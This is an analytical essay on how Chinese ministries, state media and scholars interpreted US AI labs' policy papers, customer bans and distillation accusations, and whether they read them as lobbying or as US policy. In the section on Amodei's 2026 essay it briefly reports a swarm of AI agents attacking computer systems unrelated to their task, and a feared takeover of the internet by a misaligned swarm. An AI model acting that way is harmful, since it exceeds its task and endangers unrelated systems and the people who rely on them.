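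On exports, Lehane proposed changing the Biden administration's January 2025 "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He wanted to keep the tiers and move more countries into the top one. China would stay in the bottom tier, and the United States would coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips.

Two months later, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered foreign governments data centres and local versions of ChatGPT. The company hoped to start with ten projects, and its partners would also invest in Stargate. This was mainly a sales offer that asked little of Washington. OpenAI promised to coordinate with the US government, which can use export controls to help decide where the technology goes, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) explains. By June, OpenAI was complaining in Axios' *OpenAI flags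 China's global ambitions* (2025) that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was pitching its services to governments as an alternative. The commercial-posturing reading therefore fits OpenAI for Countries better than the lobbying reading.

Anthropic published the most direct appeal, *2028*, on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing. The paper describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread across poorer countries.

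To reach the first future, the company asked Washington to do three things:

- close the gaps in its chip controls, including smuggling and Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad;
- punish distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another;
- promote American AI exports.

Anthropic gave political, military and safety reasons for democracies to lead in AI. It argued that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that limit. It also said that an army could deploy a new capability within weeks, and that if American and Chinese labs were equally advanced, each would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

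### What a request reveals about policy

A company has little reason to ask for a policy that the government has already settled on. A request therefore shows what the company wants and suggests that someone there thinks officials can still be persuaded, but it reveals much less about which way those officials are leaning. Altman would have had the same reasons to write his essay whether or not the Biden administration privately agreed with him.

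Companies also mix their requests with praise for existing policy, so a reader has to separate the two. Lehane "proposes" some measures, but on funding for data centres he supports "solutions already proposed by this Administration". His submission opens with quotations from one of Trump's executive orders and a speech by Vice President JD Vance. A reader in Beijing could rightly notice that OpenAI sounded like the White House, because here the company was repeating officials' words. OpenAI could also influence the government, since Lehane's cover note allowed the government to reuse his text without attribution.

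A company's request becomes stronger evidence of intent once the government adopts it or officials start using the company's wording. By then, however, the official act is better evidence, and the request mainly helps explain where the policy came from. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for reducing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, using more AI in federal agencies and discouraging state AI laws, all of which Lehane had requested in March. In October, OpenAI told the White House science office that it was pleased with the plan's emphasis on American leadership and on chips, data, energy and talent. But Trump had started removing AI rules in January, before OpenAI sent its submission, so the company may simply have asked for what it expected to get.

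The same method would have badly misled a Chinese official on chips. OpenAI asked the government to keep the diffusion rule in a modified form, and Anthropic asked it to strengthen the rule. Anthropic warned in *Securing America's Compute Advantage* that any delay would let Chinese firms stockpile more chips before the rule took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

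Anthropic's 2026 paper shows why each request needs to be compared with existing policy separately. The administration already favoured exporting American AI, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's proposal to do so repeats part of Trump's Action Plan. Officials were also already moving towards what Anthropic wanted on distillation. The White House science office had issued a memorandum in April, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. An official in Beijing could reasonably expect both policies to continue, but on the basis of the government's actions rather than Anthropic's endorsement.

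Chip policy was moving in the opposite direction from Anthropic's request. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University paper by three research assistants, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The Reuters report and Anthropic's paper came out during the same presidential visit.

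The Fudan researchers treat the paper as one of several signs of domestic pressure for tighter controls. They conclude that Washington was compromising, because it did not want to lose the Chinese market or give China a dependable supply of computing power. They distinguish what Anthropic wanted from what the administration did, though they do not use the word "lobbying".

They also count the White House memorandum on distillation as domestic pressure, as if one part of the government were lobbying another, which may be close to the truth. Just after the visit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to overtake the United States. Anthropic was taking a side in an argument still going on inside the administration.

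### Replies from the ministries

Chinese ministries answered American officials much more readily than they answered companies. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the next day, and Global Times took the headline of *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) from his answer. He had made the same objection two days earlier, when a reporter asked about DeepSeek.

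In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from American AI labs "on an industrial scale". Guo again replied within a day, saying there was no evidence (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). When American officials spoke of investigating and sanctioning Chinese firms over distillation, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the United States of stigmatising Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

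A search found no reply from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to Altman's essay, Amodei's essay or OpenAI's submission, though it could have missed a short answer at a briefing. According to the ministry's transcript, nobody raised Anthropic's paper at the 15 May briefing, the day after it appeared. Reporters asked about Boeing jets and beef, and whether the two presidents had discussed chip controls. When one asked about cooperation on AI, Guo replied with a single sentence in favour of "open and inclusive" development.

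Four days later, he confirmed that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing in June, the state broadcaster CCTV asked about Western commentary on an AI race. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that major countries should not own AI.

One would expect this if the ministries regarded official speeches as policy and company papers as lobbying. But spokespeople mostly answer reporters' questions, and days after a friendly summit Beijing had little reason to start a quarrel over a company's paper. The foreign ministry also had no fixed rule against commenting on companies. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the ministry answered a question about a new essay by Amodei.

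### The phrase "democratic AI"

The search turned up little Chinese scholarship on the phrase "democratic AI" and no extended analysis of it. Li Zheng's May 2025 article on Stargate came closest to discussing it, treating OpenAI's projects abroad as ordinary international cooperation. Guo's objection to ideological lines would also apply to the phrase, but he was answering a question about Vance.

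OpenAI's own definitions are open to criticism. Lehane listed three principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools, and a ban on governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other countries. None requires a country that buys the technology to hold elections. One of Stargate's first investors came from Abu Dhabi, a monarchy.

In practice, the technology's origin matters more than the definitions suggest. In a document on security for its foreign projects, OpenAI wrote about promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI". Under Lehane's export plan, a country could reach the top tier by promising to use AI in ways that increased its citizens' freedom, but data centres there might have to exclude Chinese equipment.

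American critics noticed the commercial advantage of these calls. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of preaching freedom while asking for protection from a competitor. Hendrix's *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (2025) treated "democratic AI" as branding and questioned whether a close partnership with the Trump administration was the best way to advance democracy.

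### Science and Technology Daily on Anthropic's motives

The most detailed Chinese reply to Anthropic's paper appeared in the English-language pages of Science and Technology Daily. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) made the charge of commercial self-interest in a few lines on 20 May, and *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) set out the full argument ten days later. Both pieces are in English, so they were probably aimed at foreign readers. Both are also signed, so they do not commit the Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs the newspaper.

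Liang and Hu call the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it urged tougher measures when it could have encouraged cooperation. The timing makes sense if the paper was lobbying. Trump was in Beijing, Nvidia's chief executive had joined his delegation at the last minute, and the administration was deciding how many chips to sell, so a company that opposed those sales would want to be heard that week.

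Their best evidence is that Anthropic had advertised in March and April for "geopolitical analysts" at salaries of up to $295,000. One of the jobs involved briefing government officials on competition in AI. This shows that the company was spending money to influence policy, but not whether it believed what its analysts would write.

According to the article, Anthropic has three objectives: to make itself look superior by belittling Chinese AI, to weaken its competitors and to win customers abroad. The second is hardly in dispute, since Anthropic openly wants to limit the computing power available to Chinese labs. It would also clearly gain from a government campaign to sell American AI. The charge of belittling is weaker. Anthropic did attribute much of China's progress to smuggled chips and distillation, but it also praised the "world-class talent" of Chinese labs and admitted that their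 models were not far behind. A company that only wanted to advertise its superiority would have left out the praise and the admission, but they are useful in lobbying because officials are more likely to act if the competitor is close.

Liang and Hu trace all three objectives to anxiety about prices. They cite a comparison of 11 leading models by Morph, which they call an American benchmarking company. Developers pay for AI models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models reportedly cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Anthropic had spent heavily on computing and needed high prices to recover the money, so Liang and Hu conclude that cheap Chinese models threatened its business.

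These figures show that Anthropic had business to lose, but the article gives no figures for lost customers or falling revenue. The high prices could be a sign of strength, since customers who pay several times the going rate presumably think they are getting a better product. Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because one model may need far more tokens than another. Anthropic argued in its paper that businesses were adopting China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more slowly than closed ones.

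Liang and Hu end by advising Anthropic to cut its prices and observing that a company that publicly urges "one's own government to suppress foreign competitors" is unlikely to win broad support. This is the plainest version of the lobbying reading. The article does not criticise the Trump administration. Liang and Hu may have had a diplomatic reason as well as an analytical one for separating Anthropic from the administration, since two weeks after the summit it was convenient for a state newspaper to criticise a company instead.

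Liang and Hu contrast Anthropic's proposals with dialogue, but omit the important fact that Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic argued that such talks would go best if the United States were far ahead. Beijing would surely object to that condition, and Liang and Hu could have attacked it, but they do not mention it either.

### Whether the motive explains the belief

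These arguments probably did not originate in price competition. Altman and Amodei published their essays in July and October 2024, and DeepSeek did not draw worldwide attention until January 2025. Cheap Chinese models may have made the companies more insistent. Lehane, for example, cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. But Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China before any Chinese company had visibly threatened Anthropic's prices.

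OpenAI had other commercial reasons to talk about China. Transformer's article recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". By Transformer's count, OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal. Some of those connections are strained. Competition with China is a much more obvious reason to control chip exports than to settle a copyright dispute between AI companies and authors.

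Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain as lobbying. It kept asking for stricter chip controls after the Trump administration had turned away from them, which was unlikely to win the administration's favour. It also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies and gave up their revenue. Both decisions are easier to understand if its executives believe what they write. But stricter controls would hurt its Chinese competitors, so neither decision proves that the belief is disinterested.

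Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, calls them "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies describe the national interest in ways that favor their own revenue. Their executives may be cynical or may have gradually come to believe what suits their business, but a reader in Beijing would see much the same statements either way.

American critics who make the lobbying charge are more willing than Liang and Hu to allow that the people they criticize may be sincere. The Transformer article describes some people who warn of a race as "true believers with legitimate concerns". Ding compares Anthropic's paper to religious dogma, which implies that its authors believe it, but he also accuses the company of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes.

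The American critics also challenge the argument itself, whereas Liang and Hu explicitly set its merits aside. Ding doubts that armies could absorb new AI within weeks, since electricity took decades to change how they worked. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China does not appear to be racing to build human-level AI. They say its leaders have focused on spreading existing AI through the economy, and they see no sign of a vast state project. If they are right, the companies' case is weaker, even if the companies sincerely believe it. Part of the case would remain, because Anthropic also cites surveillance and military uses of AI that it says are already under way.

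In its paper, Anthropic answers part of the criticism by writing that it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with authoritarian governments. It also makes a similar charge in return, writing that the people in China who call chip controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI reported banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

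Beijing would benefit from looser controls and Anthropic from tighter ones, but neither fact shows whether the controls work. Anthropic's remark about motives is weaker evidence on that point than the statements it cites from executives at leading Chinese labs, who say a shortage of chips is one of the main limits on their progress and blame American export controls for it.

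## Company bans and accusations against Chinese users, read as corporate choice or US policy

Frontier labs also act directly against Chinese users. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That November it accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model for espionage, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese labs of copying their models. A company can do these things without persuading any official, so they look less like lobbying than a policy paper does. Observers in Beijing can still see them as US policy, especially when an American agency later repeats a company's accusation.

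China's foreign ministry did not name anyone as responsible when Anthropic acted alone, but it blamed the United States once the US government had joined in. Newspapers and scholars were less consistent about whom they held responsible.

### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused customers inside China. On 4 September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, it extended the rule to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. It argued mainly that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. A subsidiary abroad might therefore pass on what it had built with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic added that such companies could distil its models and then compete with American and allied firms.

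The company cited legal and regulatory risks for its older restrictions, but it cited no law or government order that required the new one. It also wrote that AI companies should serve "US and allied strategic interests" and repeated its call for strong export controls. A Chinese reader could use the notice to support seeing the new restriction as a corporate choice, a defence against competitors, or an act of loyalty to Washington.

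CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported the ban as the company's own decision, taken on national security grounds. Huanqiu's headline dismissed it as "commercial hype" (Li Meng, 2025, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*). Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert, told the newspaper that AI depends on chips, storage, networks and devices as well as models. He argued that a start-up with only some of these was flattering itself if it thought Chinese companies relied on it.

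Li Meng's article also contains evidence against this interpretation. An Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times that the policy would affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a lot to give up for publicity. A company that investors had recently valued at $183 billion might have accepted that loss, but protection against competitors seems a better commercial explanation. Li Meng reported Anthropic's worry about distillation and competition, but Xiang didn't discuss it.

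In the Science and Technology Daily article *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (2025), Liang and Hu left open whether the ban came from "corporate self-awareness" or "underlying political forces". They found it unsurprising at a time of American "technological suppression", and advised technology companies not to become "pawns" in the politicisation of technology. The word "pawns" suggests that companies serve US policy, but the advice assumes they have a choice. Liang and Hu, who later wrote the newspaper's reply to Anthropic's policy paper, also quoted Nvidia's criticism of an earlier Anthropic claim about chip smuggling, so they evidently did not think American companies all wanted the same thing.

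None of these writers argued that Anthropic was simply complying with American law.

### Accusations of espionage and copying

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to SecureWorld's summary (2025), hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking into computer systems. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This was more serious for Beijing than the ban because the company was accusing the Chinese state.

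The accusations of copying concerned private Chinese companies. According to *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek on 12 February 2026 of covertly distilling its models. It did so in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so the accusation was at least partly lobbying from the start.

On 23 February, Anthropic made its own public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, only about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

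Anthropic said it had traced the accounts, in some cases to particular researchers, through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It accepted that distillation is a "widely used and legitimate training method", but complained that the labs had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also warned that models copied in this way would probably lack safeguards against misuse for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that foreign labs could pass the copied abilities to armies and surveillance agencies. The company asked other labs, cloud providers and policymakers to coordinate a response.

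Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to two senators on the banking committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives these figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic also informed White House officials.

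### Whom the foreign ministry answered

At the foreign ministry's regular briefings, reporters asked about the ban, the espionage report and Anthropic's February accusation. They also asked about distillation after US agencies had made the same accusation. The ministry's transcripts for 5 September 2025, 14 November 2025, 24 February 2026, 24 April 2026 and 9 September 2026 allow a direct comparison of its answers.

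| Date | Who had acted | The spokesperson's answer | Whom it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Anthropic, with its ban | Not familiar with the specifics; China opposes politicising trade and technology | Nobody |
| 14 November 2025 | Anthropic, with its espionage report | Not familiar with the specifics; the accusation is groundless, and China rejects smears in the name of cybersecurity | Nobody |
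| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, with its distillation accusation | "I'm not familiar with that." | Nobody |
| 24 April 2026 | The White House, with a memorandum on distillation | The claims are groundless and deliberate attacks on China's AI industry; containment must stop | "the U.S." |
| 9 September 2026 | US security agencies, with an advisory on distillation | False allegations must stop; the two countries should cooperate more | "the U.S. side" |

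The ministry's briefings do not mention OpenAI's memo because nobody asked about it. The briefing on 13 February 2026 was the last before the Spring Festival, and regular briefings did not resume until 24 February.

The stock phrases in these answers do not show who the ministry thought was responsible. On the day Guo Jiakun said he was "not familiar" with Anthropic's ban, he used the same words about tariffs that Mexico's president was considering. The phrase about politicisation is not evidence that the foreign ministry saw Washington behind the ban either, because Chinese officials have used it about more than one country. Guo asked Finland not to politicise trade in April 2026, and the commerce ministry accused the US government of politicising technology that July.

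The target of an official's criticism is more informative. At the November briefing, Lin Jian named no American body when he rejected the espionage report, although he was clearly willing to criticise one that day. A few minutes earlier, he had been asked about a House committee's scrutiny of Morgan Stanley over a Chinese mining company's share sale. He said he was unfamiliar with the business details, but attacked "the U.S. agency which keeps vilifying China".

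Mao Ning's answers on 9 September 2026 showed a similar contrast. The American security firm Calif had announced an AI-assisted tool that could break into accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Asked about it, Mao said she did not know the specifics and that China supported the use of AI for good. In her next answer, on the US agencies' advisory, she told "the U.S. side" to stop making false allegations.

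When a question concerned both companies and the US government, the ministry also blamed the government. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks Against China* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing cyber tools with AI companies. Mao called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

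An awkward case arose on 24 February 2026, when Reuters cited a senior Trump administration official who believed that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned Nvidia chips. Mao said she was "not familiar" with this either and referred only to China's known position on American chip exports. Her answer may have been short because the official was unnamed and had issued no formal document. It is equally possible that she wanted a quiet briefing on the first day back, with a visit by Trump under discussion.

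Even a perfectly regular pattern would not show what the ministry believes. Foreign ministries deal with other governments, and diplomats may not want to raise a company's status by rebuking it directly. The pattern may also reflect the journalists' questions, some of which named Anthropic and others the White House or a US agency. The ministry might have thought that Washington had encouraged Anthropic's ban but seen no advantage in saying so.

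English versions of the same Chinese remarks can also differ. In the foreign ministry's English transcript for 24 April, Guo urges the United States to stop its "containment" of Chinese science and technology. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) uses "coercion" in its version of the same remarks. An analyst who counts uses of "containment" in English texts could easily mistake a translator's choice for a change of policy.

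### Chinese explanations after Washington joined in

After the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Chinese writers could blame the US government for the first time in the distillation dispute. A month later, a research centre at Fudan University published the fullest Chinese account, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, which attributes separate motives to the companies and the government.

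According to the Fudan article, the companies were worried about their investments. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and if a competitor can cheaply get similar abilities through distillation, the money already spent becomes a burden. The companies therefore wanted the government to protect their position. The government used a vague definition of distillation to turn a technical question into a political one. The article's explanation thus combines commercial defence and lobbying by the companies with containment by the state.

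It also accuses both of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained models on data from OpenAI's GPT models without anyone calling it theft. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers found Kimi's name in its software. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

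These examples make it harder for American labs to object to copying in general, but they don't address Anthropic's more specific complaint about fraudulent accounts. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Cursor could download it without pretending to be someone else. The Fudan article also overstates the case when it describes an American consensus that distillation is theft. The article itself reports that the White House memorandum accepted "legitimate" distillation as an essential part of AI development.

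Liang and Hu offer a closer test of whether Chinese writers changed whom they held responsible, because they wrote about the companies before and after Washington joined in. In late May 2026, five weeks after the White House memorandum, they still attributed Anthropic's call for action against China to the company's worries about prices, and did not criticise the Trump administration. They blamed officials only in August, in *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026).

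Statements by two US officials prompted this second article. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Hours later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Liang and Hu now described a "recurring pattern" in which Washington alleges theft and then restricts Chinese companies. They mentioned Anthropic as the developer of the supposedly copied model and as an example of a company that keeps its technology closed, but did not blame it. Liang and Hu seem to have blamed whoever had spoken most recently. If they had changed their view of who was behind American policy, the change would probably have shown up in May.

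In Moonshot's defence, Liang and Hu argue that distillation alone could not have produced so strong a model, citing its high rankings and the design improvements Moonshot had published. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who credits the whole model to Anthropic. But a lab can do excellent engineering and also train on a competitor's outputs, and Liang and Hu never deny that Moonshot did so.

The commerce ministry responded to the accusation over Kimi K3 on 27 July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* as the first direct Chinese government response, and notes that the ministry rejected the charge of distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The ministry also said that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones, implying that there was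 little time to copy them. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which somewhat weakens this point.

The ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and did not mention Anthropic. It cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, and urged the United States to listen to "objective and rational voices" in both countries' industries. This suggests that the ministry's officials do not see American companies and their government as one bloc, but the argument is also useful to a ministry that wants to prevent sanctions, whatever its officials believe.

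*Washington's acute AI paradox* (China Daily, 7 August 2026) made a similar distinction, accusing Washington of portraying Chinese technology as dangerous while letting American companies use and distil Chinese models. It cited a new voluntary AI framework that exempted Chinese open-weight models from government safety tests, and took the exemption as an admission that the models had become too important to ignore. It added that many American companies had reportedly opposed tighter limits on such models, and concluded that the White House had accepted their argument.

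Here China Daily presents the companies as successful lobbyists and the government as hypocritical. The hypocrisy is less clear than the article suggests, because an exemption from safety tests does not give permission to distil, and companies that download an open-weight model are using what its developer chose to release. The charge is stronger against officials who call distillation itself theft than against those who object to fake accounts.

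Some commentary named a company and held its government responsible. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour ahead of planned talks between the two governments. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account wanted the United States to prove, before any substantive discussion, that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account evidently thought that Washington could impose rules on Anthropic, but this does not mean that Washington had told Anthropic to accuse anyone.

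When three US security agencies issued their advisory on 8 September, the commerce ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" that the United States had politicised (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). A year earlier, before any US agency was publicly involved, the foreign ministry had also opposed politicisation when asked about a company's ban.

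### What the sequence can show

Anthropic published its accusation two months before the White House memorandum. In between, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The day before the memorandum, a House committee approved a bill against the theft of American models. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. The Fudan researchers set out this sequence and interpret it as a coordinated campaign by industry and government.

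Lobbying explains much of the link between the companies' accusations and US policy. OpenAI wrote to a House committee in February, and Anthropic wrote to senators in June. Late that month, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that Anthropic was calling for the government's help and that existing export controls did not cover distillation on this scale. Less than four weeks later, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, which would offer some of the protection Anthropic had asked for.

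But officials may not have got the idea from the companies. According to the Fudan article, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed an information-sharing centre, partly to curb distillation. If so, the administration was interested in the problem before Anthropic mentioned it in the September ban. The companies seem to have acted first only if the chronology starts in February 2026. Officials could also have encouraged the companies in private, and the public record would look the same.

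A Chinese official should be equally careful about treating the government's statements as confirmation of Anthropic's accusation. *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* quotes the memorandum as saying that the US government "has information indicating" large-scale distillation. Anthropic had announced in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities, so some of the government's information may have come from the company. In that case, the two accusations would rest on the same evidence.

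A Chinese official who read Anthropic's February announcement as a sign of US policy would have been proved right about distillation within two months. But Anthropic also argued in the announcement that distillation made chip restrictions more necessary, and by May the US government was reportedly approving chip sales to China.

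## Calls to slow AI development, read as posturing or as containment

On 12 September 2026, four days after US security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon backed his call for a slower pace. President Trump rejected it the next day.

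Some Chinese commentators saw the essay as a plan to contain China, others saw it as a bid to protect Anthropic's business, and a few accepted that Amodei was afraid of the technology.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could exceed their ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire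 internet.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would check that they had. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

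*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he warned, the Chinese projects could pull ahead and their AI might be used to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei introduced this warning by agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

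He therefore wanted to lengthen the lead. He asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted measures against distillation and the theft of model weights, the parameters a model acquires in training. Anthropic had already asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation in May. In the new essay he argued that these restrictions make the slowdown possible, because companies that are further ahead can spend more time on safety without being overtaken.

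Amodei also acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He described China as the autocratic country with "by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

### Two texts from one newspaper

Global Times responded in Chinese on 13 September with an unsigned commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). Chinese scholars use "tech right" (科技右翼) for American technology figures whom they see as allied with the political right. Castillo and Chan called the commentary an editorial, as did *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The version that Beijing Daily reposted credits only a Global Times social media handle, so the commentary may carry less authority than an editorial.

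According to the commentary, the essay is on the surface a "rational" statement about safety, but it contains measures on chips, distillation and stolen weights that would hold China back. Amodei wanted to impose these measures first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards, on conditions. The writer infers from this order that the real purpose is to contain China's AI, protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and keep China out of global AI governance. The writer compares the essay with Washington's "Silicon Peace" (硅和平) initiative, which also left China out.

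The commentary ends by objecting that no one can exclude China, because it supplies so much of the world's AI so openly. It adds that trying to exclude it would raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

The commentary correctly describes Amodei as wanting restrictions before a joint slowdown, and wanting them to widen the American lead. Its conclusion about Washington has less support. The only evidence linking the essay to the US government is the resemblance between Amodei's proposals and American policy, and a company's lobbying for that policy would produce the same resemblance. The charge that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global governance is also hard to reconcile with the commentary's own statement that he wanted to negotiate with China. He proposed including China in talks once it had fallen further behind, an offer Beijing could reasonably reject without calling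 it exclusion.

Better protection for model weights doesn't belong among the three supposed containment measures, because it would hold back only someone who meant to steal the weights.

The label "tech right" is also an odd fit for Amodei. Musk, who supported the essay, is a more plausible member of that group. The label appears only in the commentary's headline, while the text refers to "some people" in American technology circles. Beijing Daily reposted the commentary early on Sunday, Washington time, so the writer almost certainly did not yet know that Trump would reject Amodei's appeal.

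A day later, the newspaper's English report gave a different main explanation in its headline, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). Its reporters had interviewed three Chinese experts on Sunday.

Xiang Ligang, the telecommunications expert who had dismissed Anthropic's 2025 ban as hype, accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Amodei accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models so that the United States could pull further ahead.

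The two positions are consistent if Amodei expected China to bargain more readily from a weaker position, in line with Anthropic's May paper. Xiang's objection is stronger as a prediction about Beijing. A government losing access to chips has little reason to slow down voluntarily and may suspect that the other side will use any pause to extend its lead.

Xiang said that Amodei's position reflected the views of some Americans, including certain officials, who wanted to contain Chinese AI, though he did not describe Amodei as speaking for the US government. The newspaper gave Bessent as an example of someone with those views. It could have made the connection more directly, because Amodei had cited Bessent himself, but it left out his words of agreement when it quoted his warning.

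Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei's remarks reflected several considerations, including commercial ones. Xiao argued that Chinese open-source models were improving quickly and challenging Anthropic's closed models on cost, on performance and in attracting developers around the world. Xiao concluded that Amodei wanted further limits on Chinese companies' access to American models and technology because they would protect Anthropic's advantage.

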